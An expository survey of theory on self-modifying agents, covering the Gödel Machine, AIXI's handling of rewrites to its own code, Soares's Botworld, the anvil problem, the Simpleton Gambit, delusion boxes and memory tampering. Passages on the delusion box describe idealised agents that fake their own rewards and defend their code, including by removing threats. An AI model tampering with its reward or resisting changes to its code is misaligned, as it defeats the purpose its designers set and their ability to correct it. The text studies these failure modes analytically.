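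Proving anything about p may be especially hard if the machine's axioms specify only a set of possible environments. A proof must then hold for every distribution in the set that is compatible with what the machine has observed. If p were 0.99 under all of them except one, and 0.7 under that one, the machine could not prove that p is above 0.75. A Bayesian agent would average over the distributions and install the rewrite unless it gave the 0.7 distribution a very high weight.

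Adding AIXI's universal prior to the axioms would provide the weights, but it would not make the proof easy. To show that p is above 0.75, the machine would need an upper limit on the total weight of the programs under which the rewrite fails. It can find programs that fit its history by running them, but no general method can identify all the programs that will never fit it.

Schmidhuber argues for proof on the grounds that an agent cannot evaluate a way of behaving just by trying it. The full effects might take the rest of its life to appear, so it could test only one option. An agent can use a proof to predict the result, but it can also make predictions without proving them.

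The rule also leaves one of Omohundro's loopholes open, because it covers changes made by switchprog but not the solver's ordinary outputs. A solver that controls a robot could build a second machine with different code without a proof.

### Schmidhuber's comparison with AIXI and AIXItl

Schmidhuber objects that AIXI generally needs unlimited computation for every new input. He does not argue that AIXI would choose bad rewrites. He compares the Gödel Machine in more detail with AIXItl, which also relies on proofs.

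The main difference is that AIXItl can't change its proof searcher or the procedure that chooses among its candidate programs. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown from these at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent with a limited life can't ignore such a constant, though computer scientists often do when they study how running time grows with problem size. The Gödel Machine's utility function accounts for such lost time, and the machine can rewrite any software that causes it.

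The Gödel Machine also needs to prove less than AIXItl, which accepts a program only after proving that the program's estimates of its own reward are valid for every possible history. The Gödel Machine has to prove only that making a particular rewrite at a particular time is better than not making it. It can pursue goals other than expected reward, and it doesn't need AIXItl's technical restrictions on the environment.

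The Gödel Machine could achieve these advantages, but it is not guaranteed to. It begins with a slow searcher of its own, which it can replace only after that searcher finds a suitable proof. If the searcher never finds one, the machine remains slow.

Schmidhuber suggests that AIXItl could serve as the Gödel Machine's initial solver. Suppose the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. AIXItl would first spend a very long time searching for proofs and earn nothing. If the axioms describe the lever, there may be a short proof that the machine should interrupt this search and start pressing. The Gödel Machine could then replace AIXItl almost immediately. The proof depends on knowledge about the lever that AIXItl does not have, so part of the Gödel Machine's advantage here comes from its axioms rather than from its ability to rewrite code.

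### Attempts to build a Gödel Machine

Bas Steunebrink worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation of the Gödel Machine at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. He described it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His version has a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides computing time between them. The searcher can modify all three, including itself.

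Steunebrink first needed a programming system in which running code could safely inspect and change itself, so he built one called Sleight. Each process in Sleight can read and modify its own program, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing, and can do the same to other processes. A process can damage itself beyond repair, but it cannot crash the virtual machine, the software that runs all the processes.

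A self-modifying program must also be able to inspect itself at the right moment. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. By default, inspection pauses the process being inspected. A program can instead let the process continue, but it may then observe itself changing because it is being observed.

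Steunebrink considered this part solved but described the implementation as a whole as "ongoing work". He was still encoding a formal description of how the system runs, which the searcher would need for its proofs. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle a running program that contained the prover itself. Another possible obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result about what a proof system can prove about itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that simple proof-based agents may be unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

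Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program a Gödel Machine, start it and wait for it to become highly intelligent. He thought people might have to teach, test and correct such systems as they do children, and he was also working on a design of that kind.

### Tests in place of proofs

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had used a less demanding rule, the success-story algorithm, which lets a learner modify itself without a proof and checks the results later. The algorithm undoes a modification if reward has not grown faster over the whole time since it was made. This avoids the search for proofs, but it works only if the learner can survive its mistakes and reverse them.

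*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading and editing software. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies its results on a set of programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit software, even if it scores lower than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on one coding test, SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the self-improvements also helped the agents make further improvements. But the agents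 could not change the language model or the procedure for selecting parents, so the system still relied on a separate, fixed rule for self-improvement.

The SWE-bench result is less reliable than it first appeared. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The Polyglot result is separate evidence of improvement, and the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having been developed on it. Later systems keep the tests but change how they guide the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses "comparative evolution" to improve coding agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*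 (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it makes possible.

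## Can standard AIXI represent a change to its own code?

Standard AIXI can represent a change to its own code only indirectly, as an event after which the environment ignores its outputs. Its formula has no term for an action that changes how AIXI will choose later actions. AIXI therefore only partly meets the argument's first premise, that an agent's hypotheses represent how its actions affect its later behaviour.

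### The later actions in AIXI's formula

When AIXI evaluates an action, its formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. The formula sums over every percept the environment might return, but not over other ways the next action might be produced, such as by a new program or a damaged circuit.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot with two cycles left. In the first cycle, it can install a program that will always output "left", and a teacher gives it a reward of 0.1 for doing so. In the second cycle, "right" earns 1 and "left" earns nothing. Installing the program therefore leads to a total of 0.1, and refusing leads to a total of 1. But if AIXI's hypotheses all describe environments that respond to its outputs, it expects to choose "right" in the second cycle whatever it does in the first. It values installing at 1.1, so it installs the program and gets 0.1 instead of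 1. AIXI can also miss the benefits of a good rewrite, because the formula calculates value as if later choices will be perfect with or without it.

In Hutter's second definition, the agent picks a complete policy p instead of one action at a time. The policy and the environment program q together determine the whole history, with p supplying every action. Hutter models p and q as two machines that share only two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Nothing q writes on the percept tape can alter p. He proves that the two definitions lead to the same actions.

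Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

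### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI could avoid the robot's mistake if one of its hypotheses described the whole world exactly, including the machine that runs AIXI. It has no such hypothesis, because each hypothesis is a program, and a program that described the machine exactly would have to compute AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do this. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as having a higher level of incomputability than any environment it considers.

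This breaks the "grain of truth" condition, which requires an agent's prior to give some probability to the true environment. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically work well only if their hypothesis class includes that environment. For AIXI this is usually a weak assumption, because its class contains every computable environment, but it fails when the environment contains AIXI itself.

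AIXItl has a similar problem even though it is computable. Its own cycle takes far longer than the t steps it allows each candidate program, so no candidate has time to run a copy of AIXItl.

### Environments that ignore AIXI's outputs

The best argument that AIXI can represent a change to its own code is that its hypotheses only need to predict what it will perceive after the change, and don't need to contain AIXI itself. For any environment program q and any computable successor program s, there is another program, q′, that behaves exactly like q until AIXI outputs "install". From then on, q′ ignores AIXI's actions, runs s to determine the robot's actions, and uses q to compute the resulting percepts. Since q′ is computable, it is in AIXI's hypothesis class and has a positive weight.

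Under q′, the later maxima in AIXI's formula have no effect, because the percepts after "install" are the same whatever AIXI outputs. The value of installing is then the expected reward of letting s act in q, which is what an agent needs to know about a rewrite. If AIXI assigns probability w to q′ and 1 − w to q, it values installing the "left" program at 0.1 + (1 − w). This is less than 1 whenever w is above 0.1, so AIXI would refuse the program even if it thought q′ fairly unlikely.

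AIXI can also learn about such changes from experience. If a technician unplugs the robot's arm every evening, AIXI's outputs have no effect until morning, and AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predict this. AIXI might also see technicians reprogram other robots. AIXI can therefore consider being replaced, in the sense that it can represent any computable successor. It evaluates the successor correctly if it gives enough weight to the right hypothesis.

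It is difficult for AIXI to give that hypothesis enough weight before the first rewrite, because q and q′ make the same predictions until AIXI installs something. Until then, their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If q′ is 20 bits longer, it has less than a millionth of the weight of q, and AIXI will install the harmful program. The first installation would be strong evidence for q′, but by then AIXI would no longer be in control. Evidence about other robots helps only if the hypotheses that explain it also apply to AIXI's own robot.

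The hypothesis q′ may not always be longer, because a detailed simulation of the robot's physics may need extra code to exempt the output wire from the laws that govern everything else. The lengths also depend on the universal machine, so no general calculation shows which kind of hypothesis AIXI would favour.

The successor s must be computable, so AIXI can represent its replacement by a chess program but not by a slightly edited AIXI that is still incomputable. AIXI's guarantee of accurate predictions about its own policy also does not extend to s.

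AIXI can also fail to connect its choices with the hardware that produces them. Its formula feeds each action into the simulation from outside. Even if a hypothesis perfectly predicts the contents of the robot's memory chips, heat that corrupts the simulated chips doesn't change the actions AIXI expects to take. AIXI would therefore have no reason to protect the chips unless the hypothesis also included a switch like the one in q′.

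### Soares's Botworld game

In 2014, Nate Soares of MIRI described a game that AIXItl cannot win because winning requires changing its own code. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry their programs in memory registers that other robots can read.

The grid has two cells and the game lasts five steps. The player programs a robot called Rob, who starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega, a robot with a fixed program, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields against attack. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end.

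Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if it can see that Rob is about to do the same. It reads only Rob's first eight registers rather than trying to simulate Rob, whose program may be enormous. Those registers must contain a short program that waits, drops the cargo and waits again. Rob can keep any other code in the remaining registers and return to it after that. Omega may therefore turn down some honest robots, but a dishonest one cannot fool it.

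To win, Rob moves right in the first step and arranges its registers in the second. Both robots drop their cargo in the third. Rob picks up the $100 in the fourth and goes home in the fifth. Soares wrote a short program that does this, but it doesn't learn anything because he built the solution into it.

Soares then imagines AIXItl running on Rob's registers. It receives percepts through one register and writes its actions to another. The game repeats forever and Rob's memory carries over, so AIXItl has as much time as it needs to learn the rules. But however large AIXItl is, it never gets the $100, because it controls only what it writes to the output register, and Omega inspects the registers that hold AIXItl's program. Unlimited computation wouldn't help, so even AIXI would fail in an incomputable version of Botworld.

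Few real agents will demand to read each other's code in this way, so Soares adds a game in which Omega measures heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit Omega, but must do a long computation to find out how to exploit it. Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

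A cautious Omega defects if Rob's computer heats up. An agent that could suspend its heavy computation would cooperate and earn 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and cannot stop, so it earns 1.

### Objections to Soares's argument

Soares's readers replied that AIXItl fails in Botworld because nobody connected its output to the program registers. In the same way, any robot that runs AIXItl needs a component that turns its outputs into movements, and if that component cannot move the robot to the right, no program can make it do so. If AIXItl were outside Botworld and its action were to choose Rob's program, it could learn to write the winning one.

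Soares agreed with the last point, but answered that any agent people build will be inside the world, so its code will affect what happens even though its output channel does not control that code. He also accepted that a designer could connect the channel to the program registers. The machine would then be AIXItl only until its first change, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of its environment.

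The Botworld game therefore shows only that AIXItl lacks access to its code, not that it cannot represent a change to it. A Gödel Machine that could write only to the output register would also lose. If AIXItl had access, the representation problem would appear, because AIXItl would have to predict what each change would do.

One reader suggested a way to provide access without letting AIXItl destroy itself. AIXItl would run inside a larger program that saves a backup of it, runs whatever program it outputs, and then restores the backup. The programming language would allow only programs that are certain to finish and cannot touch the backup. AIXItl could then learn which programs earn reward, much as it learns about any other action. This could satisfy Omega, which doesn't care what is in Rob's other registers. But AIXItl couldn't improve itself permanently, because the larger program would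 restore the same AIXItl every time. It also couldn't protect the backup if the environment interfered with it.

Other readers thought that an agent with direct access to its registers would almost certainly break itself before it learned how they worked. They pointed out that this is true of any agent that starts out knowing little about its environment, and that Soares's short program wins only because he knew the game. Soares conceded that someone might train a variant of AIXItl to win, but he didn't know how, or whether it was possible.

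Some also objected that humans can't reprogram their brains at will either. Soares replied that an ideal agent should still be able to win the game. He regarded the difficulty as one of choosing the right prior, and did not claim that AIXI's method of learning from evidence was at fault. He preferred to study self-modification with models that put the agent's code in the environment from the start.

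### The anvil problem

An agent cannot learn from an experiment that destroys it. Researchers call this the anvil problem, after the example of an agent that drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. A robot can learn that fire damages its arm by burning the arm once, but it can't learn from erasing its whole program.

AIXI's prior does contain a representation of such an ending. Some of the programs in it print percepts for a while and then print nothing more. No general method can identify and remove all of these programs, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying:

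$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)$$

Here h is the history, a is the action, e is a possible percept and ξ is AIXI's universal mixture. If the probabilities of all the percepts add up to 0.97, AIXI estimates a 3% chance that the action will kill it.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward. AIXI can therefore take its destruction into account without an explicit concept of death. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when all rewards are positive and it has a better option, but seeks death when all rewards are negative, because zero is then the best available result.

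This can change whether the agent installs a risky rewrite. In the earlier example, keeping the code was worth 6, a successful rewrite was worth 8 and a failed one was worth 0. Suppose that these totals cover ten cycles and that failure destroys the agent. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, keeping the code is worth −4 and a successful rewrite is worth −2, but a failed one is still worth 0. If the rewrite succeeds with probability p, installing it is now worth −2p. This is always more than −4, so the agent will install the rewrite whatever p is, and the value of installing it is highest when it is certain to fail. Subtracting a constant would not change the agent's choice if the probabilities added up to 1.

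Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect to limit self-improvement. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, instead of continuing to become more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying is unreliable because AIXI only ever observes its own survival. Suppose it considers two equally likely environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle. After it has survived 20 cycles, the dangerous environment is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, times as likely as the safe one. AIXI then estimates the risk in the next cycle at about 1%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the actions AIXI takes, its estimated risk approaches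 zero whatever the true risk is. A robot that survived a series of dangerous rewrites by luck would grow more confident that rewriting itself was safe.

AIXI may never learn what would happen if it took an action that it avoids. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe and can go on believing that it would be fatal. It can likewise avoid a fatal rewrite of its code, but only if its prior or other experience already suggests the danger. Some of Soares's readers proposed giving an inexperienced agent an instinct for self-preservation, or a guardian to keep it from harming itself until it had learned enough.

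The missing probability also covers only failures that end the stream of percepts. A bad rewrite may instead leave the robot running a worse program, and AIXI needs a hypothesis like q′ to represent that.

### How the prior can decide whether AIXI tries a rewrite

Even if AIXI has the right hypotheses, its prior may stop it from ever testing them. The formula for Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how strong this effect can be. It combines an ordinary universal mixture ξ with ν, the environment that gives no reward after any departure from the policy π:

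$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives ν a probability of about 0.99 and ξ the remaining 0.0099, and following π never changes these probabilities.

Suppose that π never installs a rewrite and has a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that under ξ a certain rewrite would raise this to 1. AIXI values the rewrite at only 0.0099 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or about 0.01, so it keeps its code. It will do so as long as π's value under ξ stays above 0.01. If π instead installs a particular harmful rewrite in the first cycle, the same construction can make AIXI install that rewrite.

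Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. Every program for the universal machine begins with m arbitrary bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions in one cycle. All m-bit strings have the same weight, so both actions lead to the same percepts on average. AIXI then has no preference between installing a rewrite and keeping its code, and its tie-breaking rule determines which it does.

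These priors are unnatural, but excluding them is hard. One could require that the machine behind the prior can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translation, but the dogmatic machine meets this requirement, since the translation takes only 7 bits when ε is 0.01. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, but its length depends on π, and a policy that never rewrites anything may be simple enough to keep it short. Both tests also require an ordinary machine for comparison, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose one.

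The problem also remains with fewer hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adapts the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward once the agent deviates, and it gives the second environment much more weight.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling as a way to escape a bad prior. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a time as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would initially pick an ordinary hypothesis about once in a hundred draws. It might then try the rewrite and discover that the threatened punishment does not exist.

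But exploring a rewrite is dangerous, because the agent may not be able to undo it. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet one standard for successful exploration by entering a trap, where rewards may be very low but the best remaining policy is simple. A fatal rewrite would be such a trap, because every later reward would be zero whatever the agent did. The agent would then be acting optimally by this standard.

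## What do AIXI-like agents do when their code can be changed?

An agent that maximises expected reward may agree to become less intelligent if offered enough reward, and it will feed itself fake rewards if it can. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied such cases by making the agent's code part of the world, where the environment can access it. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an agent that can rewrite its own code, which the environment can read but not change. The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), also lets the environment change the code and lets the agent alter its own inputs.

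### Four kinds of agent

Both papers compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but want different things. The second paper gives their common value function as

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

Here t is the cycle in which the agent is choosing, h is a possible history and |h| is its length in cycles. The prior ρ can be AIXI's universal prior or another one. The utility function u scores each history, and the weight w determines how much that score matters to the agent at time t. The agents differ only in u and w:

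| Agent | Utility u(h) after cycle k | Weight w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, r_k, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to m cycles ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if this cycle achieves the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the latest observation was the one that ρ made most likely, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m cycles ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 exactly m cycles ahead, otherwise 0 |

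AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the universal prior. The goal-seeking agent can achieve its goal only once, and each cycle of delay halves the goal's value, so the agent hurries. Its goal depends only on its observations, such as a camera image of a finished house.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The quantity ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environment programs that fit the history, so it falls whenever an observation eliminates some of them. Suppose four programs fit, each with a weight of 0.25. If all four predict the same result for an action, the action leaves ρ(h) at 1. If they split two against two, ρ(h) falls to 0.5. If they split one against three, the expected value of ρ(h) is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. The agent therefore prefers the action that splits its hypotheses evenly.

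### The Simpleton Gambit

The Simpleton Gambit offers an agent the highest possible utility if it turns itself into a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever. Orseau and Ring introduced it to examine whether agents would rewrite themselves to their own detriment. An environment with read access to the agent's code can check that the agent has become a simpleton before fulfilling the offer.

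A utility maximiser that trusts the offer accepts it, since nothing else could bring more utility. But if the offer is false, the agent gets a low payoff and can no longer do anything about it, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on an online forum, points out. The form of payment that would tempt each agent follows from its utility function:

- The reinforcement-learning agent accepts a reward of 1 in every cycle. Suppose that it expects a total of 6 over the next ten cycles if it refuses. As a simpleton it would get 10 if the offer is genuine and nothing if it is false. It accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.
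- The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will show it the achieved goal sooner than it could achieve the goal itself. It has no use for its intelligence afterwards, because the goal counts only once.
- The prediction-seeking agent accepts if the environment will send it something easy to predict, such as endless zeros. The simpleton can't make predictions, but the utility function compares each observation with ρ's forecast, whatever code the agent is running.
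- The knowledge-seeking agent refuses any payment in reward. A simpleton can't carry out experiments that need a different action, so the agent accepts only if the environment offers more information than those experiments would provide. It might accept if the environment revealed its own program to simpletons and to nobody else.

The reinforcement-learning agent gives up its intelligence because intelligence is only a means to reward. It judges the rewrite correctly, although its designer may have wanted a capable machine. Ring and Orseau call an agent "mortal" if it can change into a program that no longer maximises its utility.

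In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considers a gambit that also changes the agent's utility function to one that is always at its maximum. An agent that scores each cycle by the function it has at the time accepts if the later gains outweigh any immediate loss. An agent that scores every cycle by its final function always accepts. One of Heinisch's readers proposed an agent that refuses because it judges the future by its current goals, even though it knows they will change. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it judges the future by the goals it will have then.

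### The delusion box

A delusion box is any device that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. A robot has one, for example, if it can reprogram the hardware that delivers its rewards. In Ring and Orseau's model, each action consists of an ordinary action on the world and a program d for the box. If the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). The box initially passes on everything unchanged. In this version of the model, the agent can reprogram the box but not its own code.

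The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1. Let P be its probability that a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it would earn honestly if there were one. Using the box then brings an average reward of at least P. Honest behaviour brings r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

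If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to become as sure as the argument requires.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself that it has achieved its goal. If the shortest convincing sequence of observations takes 3 cycles and achieving the goal takes 10, faking is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and the real achievement is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent fakes the goal if P is above 1/128.

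The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce a simple sequence that the agent can always predict. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do this as soon as it thinks a box is more likely than not to exist. It should come to think so before it can predict its real environment well, because it will make fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything else about the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently, because it can't learn much from observations that it wrote itself. Those observations can help it conclude that a box exists, but to tell apart the many environments that contain one, it must look at the world. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

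The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only its reward, so it can still see the world and plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can no longer see the world because they must replace their observations.

Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they are formal in style. The argument about reward is the easiest to accept, because it only compares a fake reward of 1 with an honest average below 1.

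The delusion box matters for self-modification because a rewrite of the agent's code can have the same effect. In the earlier example, keeping the old code was worth 6 and a rewrite that worked was worth 8. Suppose these totals cover ten cycles. A rewrite that sets the reward input to 1 in every cycle would then be worth 10 if it worked. If the agent gives it a 90% chance of working and expects no reward if it fails, the expected total is 9, which is more than the 8 from a useful rewrite that is certain to work. The agent therefore chooses to fix its reward input and does none of the work its designer wanted.

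Requiring a proof before each rewrite would not help. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel Machine, which has this requirement, would not prevent an agent from using the box. If the machine's utility is the sum of its reward inputs, the target theorem it must prove before rewriting itself to fake those inputs may be true and even easy to prove. A separate self-improvement rule could prevent this only if it judged rewrites by something other than the agent's own reward.

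### When the environment can write to the code

To study agents whose code the environment can change, Ring and Orseau give each action a third part, the agent's proposal for its next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. The agent values an action a by

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o,c \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h',\,c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

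where c is the returned code and h′ is the history extended by the action and its result. AIXI's formula would take the maximum over the next action at this point. This one uses c(h′), the action that the new code would choose.

This change fixes the representation problem. In the earlier example of the robot and the "left" program, AIXI valued installing the program at 1.1. The new formula uses the program's actual choice and gives 0.1, so the robot refuses to install it and earns 1. The agent can therefore choose among rewrites as it chooses among other actions, provided that ρ correctly predicts which code will run. But it is no longer standard AIXI, because its value function is different.

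The model still keeps one part of the agent outside the world, the infinitely fast device that runs its code. The agent can therefore think for as long as it likes without losing time. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this assumption too and has the environment compute the agent.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle when it has its original code and 0 otherwise. It benefits from learning about threats, but it can stop exploring too soon. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0. The agent eventually stops taking that action, so it will never find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful.

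Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like this survival agent. They consider a special case with two possible programs, the original and a simpleton that makes the box output a reward of 0. An optimal agent keeps its reward at 1 while the original program runs, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton takes over. The two agents therefore have the same utility in every cycle and make the same choices. The real reward from the world no longer matters to the agent, except as information about threats.

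The match is exact only if the agent has just those two programs to choose from. If it could also switch to a faster program that kept the reward at 1, the survival agent would refuse, because its code would no longer be the original. The reinforcement-learning agent would lose nothing by switching, and would have a reason to switch if the new program were better at defending the box. It might go on improving itself, but the improvements would serve to protect its fake reward.

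The result also applies only to the optimal agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

The other agents also have to protect their code, and for two of them this conflicts with using the box. A goal-seeking agent that fills its inputs with fake observations can't see threats. It might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the world, if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar problem, because it can't watch for danger without seeing things it may fail to predict.

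The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its code, since a simpleton can't plan experiments, and the risk of losing it makes the agent more cautious. But an agent can keep its code intact and learn nothing, so Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

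Such an agent does what its utility function describes, but few designers want a machine that only gathers knowledge, and the knowledge may not even be useful. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a flaw in a knowledge-seeker that maximises the entropy, or unpredictability, of its observations. In a random environment, noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in. It might watch static on a television because it can never predict the next frame. An alternative design maximises the expected change in the agent's beliefs about its environment, so it has no reason to watch noise that gives no evidence about which environment it is in.

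### When the environment can alter the memory

An agent estimates the value of a rewrite from its record of the past. If that record is false, the agent can reason perfectly and still choose badly. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) protects the agent's code but lets the environment replace its memory in every cycle. The agent first treats whatever it finds in its memory as its true history.

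Orseau and Ring prove that an agent can detect some false memories. It knows its own policy, so it can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the record contains a different action, the record is false.

They also prove that an environment can avoid this check and keep altering the memory for as long as the agent runs. For example, the environment can repeatedly let the record grow by ten cycles, delete the last five, and change the last remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, so the agent doesn't detect the changes, even though it loses half of its experience.

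A reliable clock would reveal these deletions, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue informally that a clock doesn't protect every agent, because an environment that can predict what the agent would have done can fabricate a history of the right length. In some environments, the reinforcement-learning agent stops exploring and the prediction-seeking agent settles into a fixed pattern, so the environment can deceive either of them without limit. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable in this way, so the environment can deceive it only finitely often. Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this last argument, because the environment might be able to turn a real history into a false but consistent one without predicting the agent.

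Their third theorem shows that a memory-altering environment can make any deterministic agent fail. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. After the first cycle, the environment resets the agent to the same memory each time and records which action it takes. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the other action and 0 if it repeats the recorded one. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory, so it gets no reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets a reward of 1 about half the time.

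AIXI is deterministic, so it would also earn nothing. It would gain a lot if its code were rewritten to make it toss coins, but it cannot calculate this because its formula assumes that its memory is accurate. An ideal agent can therefore have room to improve if the assumptions behind its definition are false.

Orseau and Ring try to design an agent that allows for tampering. It knows only its present memory m, not how long it has been running or what it did before. It can't simply work out its past actions, because they depended on earlier memories that it no longer has and on its expectations about the future. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by treating all possible past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. The probability of finding memory m is then

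$$\rho^*(m) = \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{q} w_q \sum_{t} \gamma_t\, \frac{N_q(t,m)}{|A|^t}$$

where w_q is the prior weight of environment q, |A| is the number of possible actions, and N_q(t, m) is the number of action sequences of length t after which q produces m. The weights γ_t favour earlier times and add up to Γ. If the memory is simply a copy of the agent's last 20 actions, with two actions to choose from, only one sequence in about a million produces any particular memory. An environment that always produces that memory gets no such penalty, though it may have a lower prior weight. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

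### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it from what he knows about them. Watching a film of happy dogs wouldn't change his view of how happy his own dogs are.

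Hibbard's agent first learns a model q of its environment. The model has internal states z, which represent facts that the agent may not observe directly. The agent then calculates the utility of a history as

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h,q)\; u_q(h,z)$$

where P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given the history and the model, and u_q scores the history together with the state. If an agent's utility is 1 when a certain person is healthy and 0 otherwise, then u(h) is its probability that the person is healthy. Fake images don't raise this probability if the agent knows that it made them.

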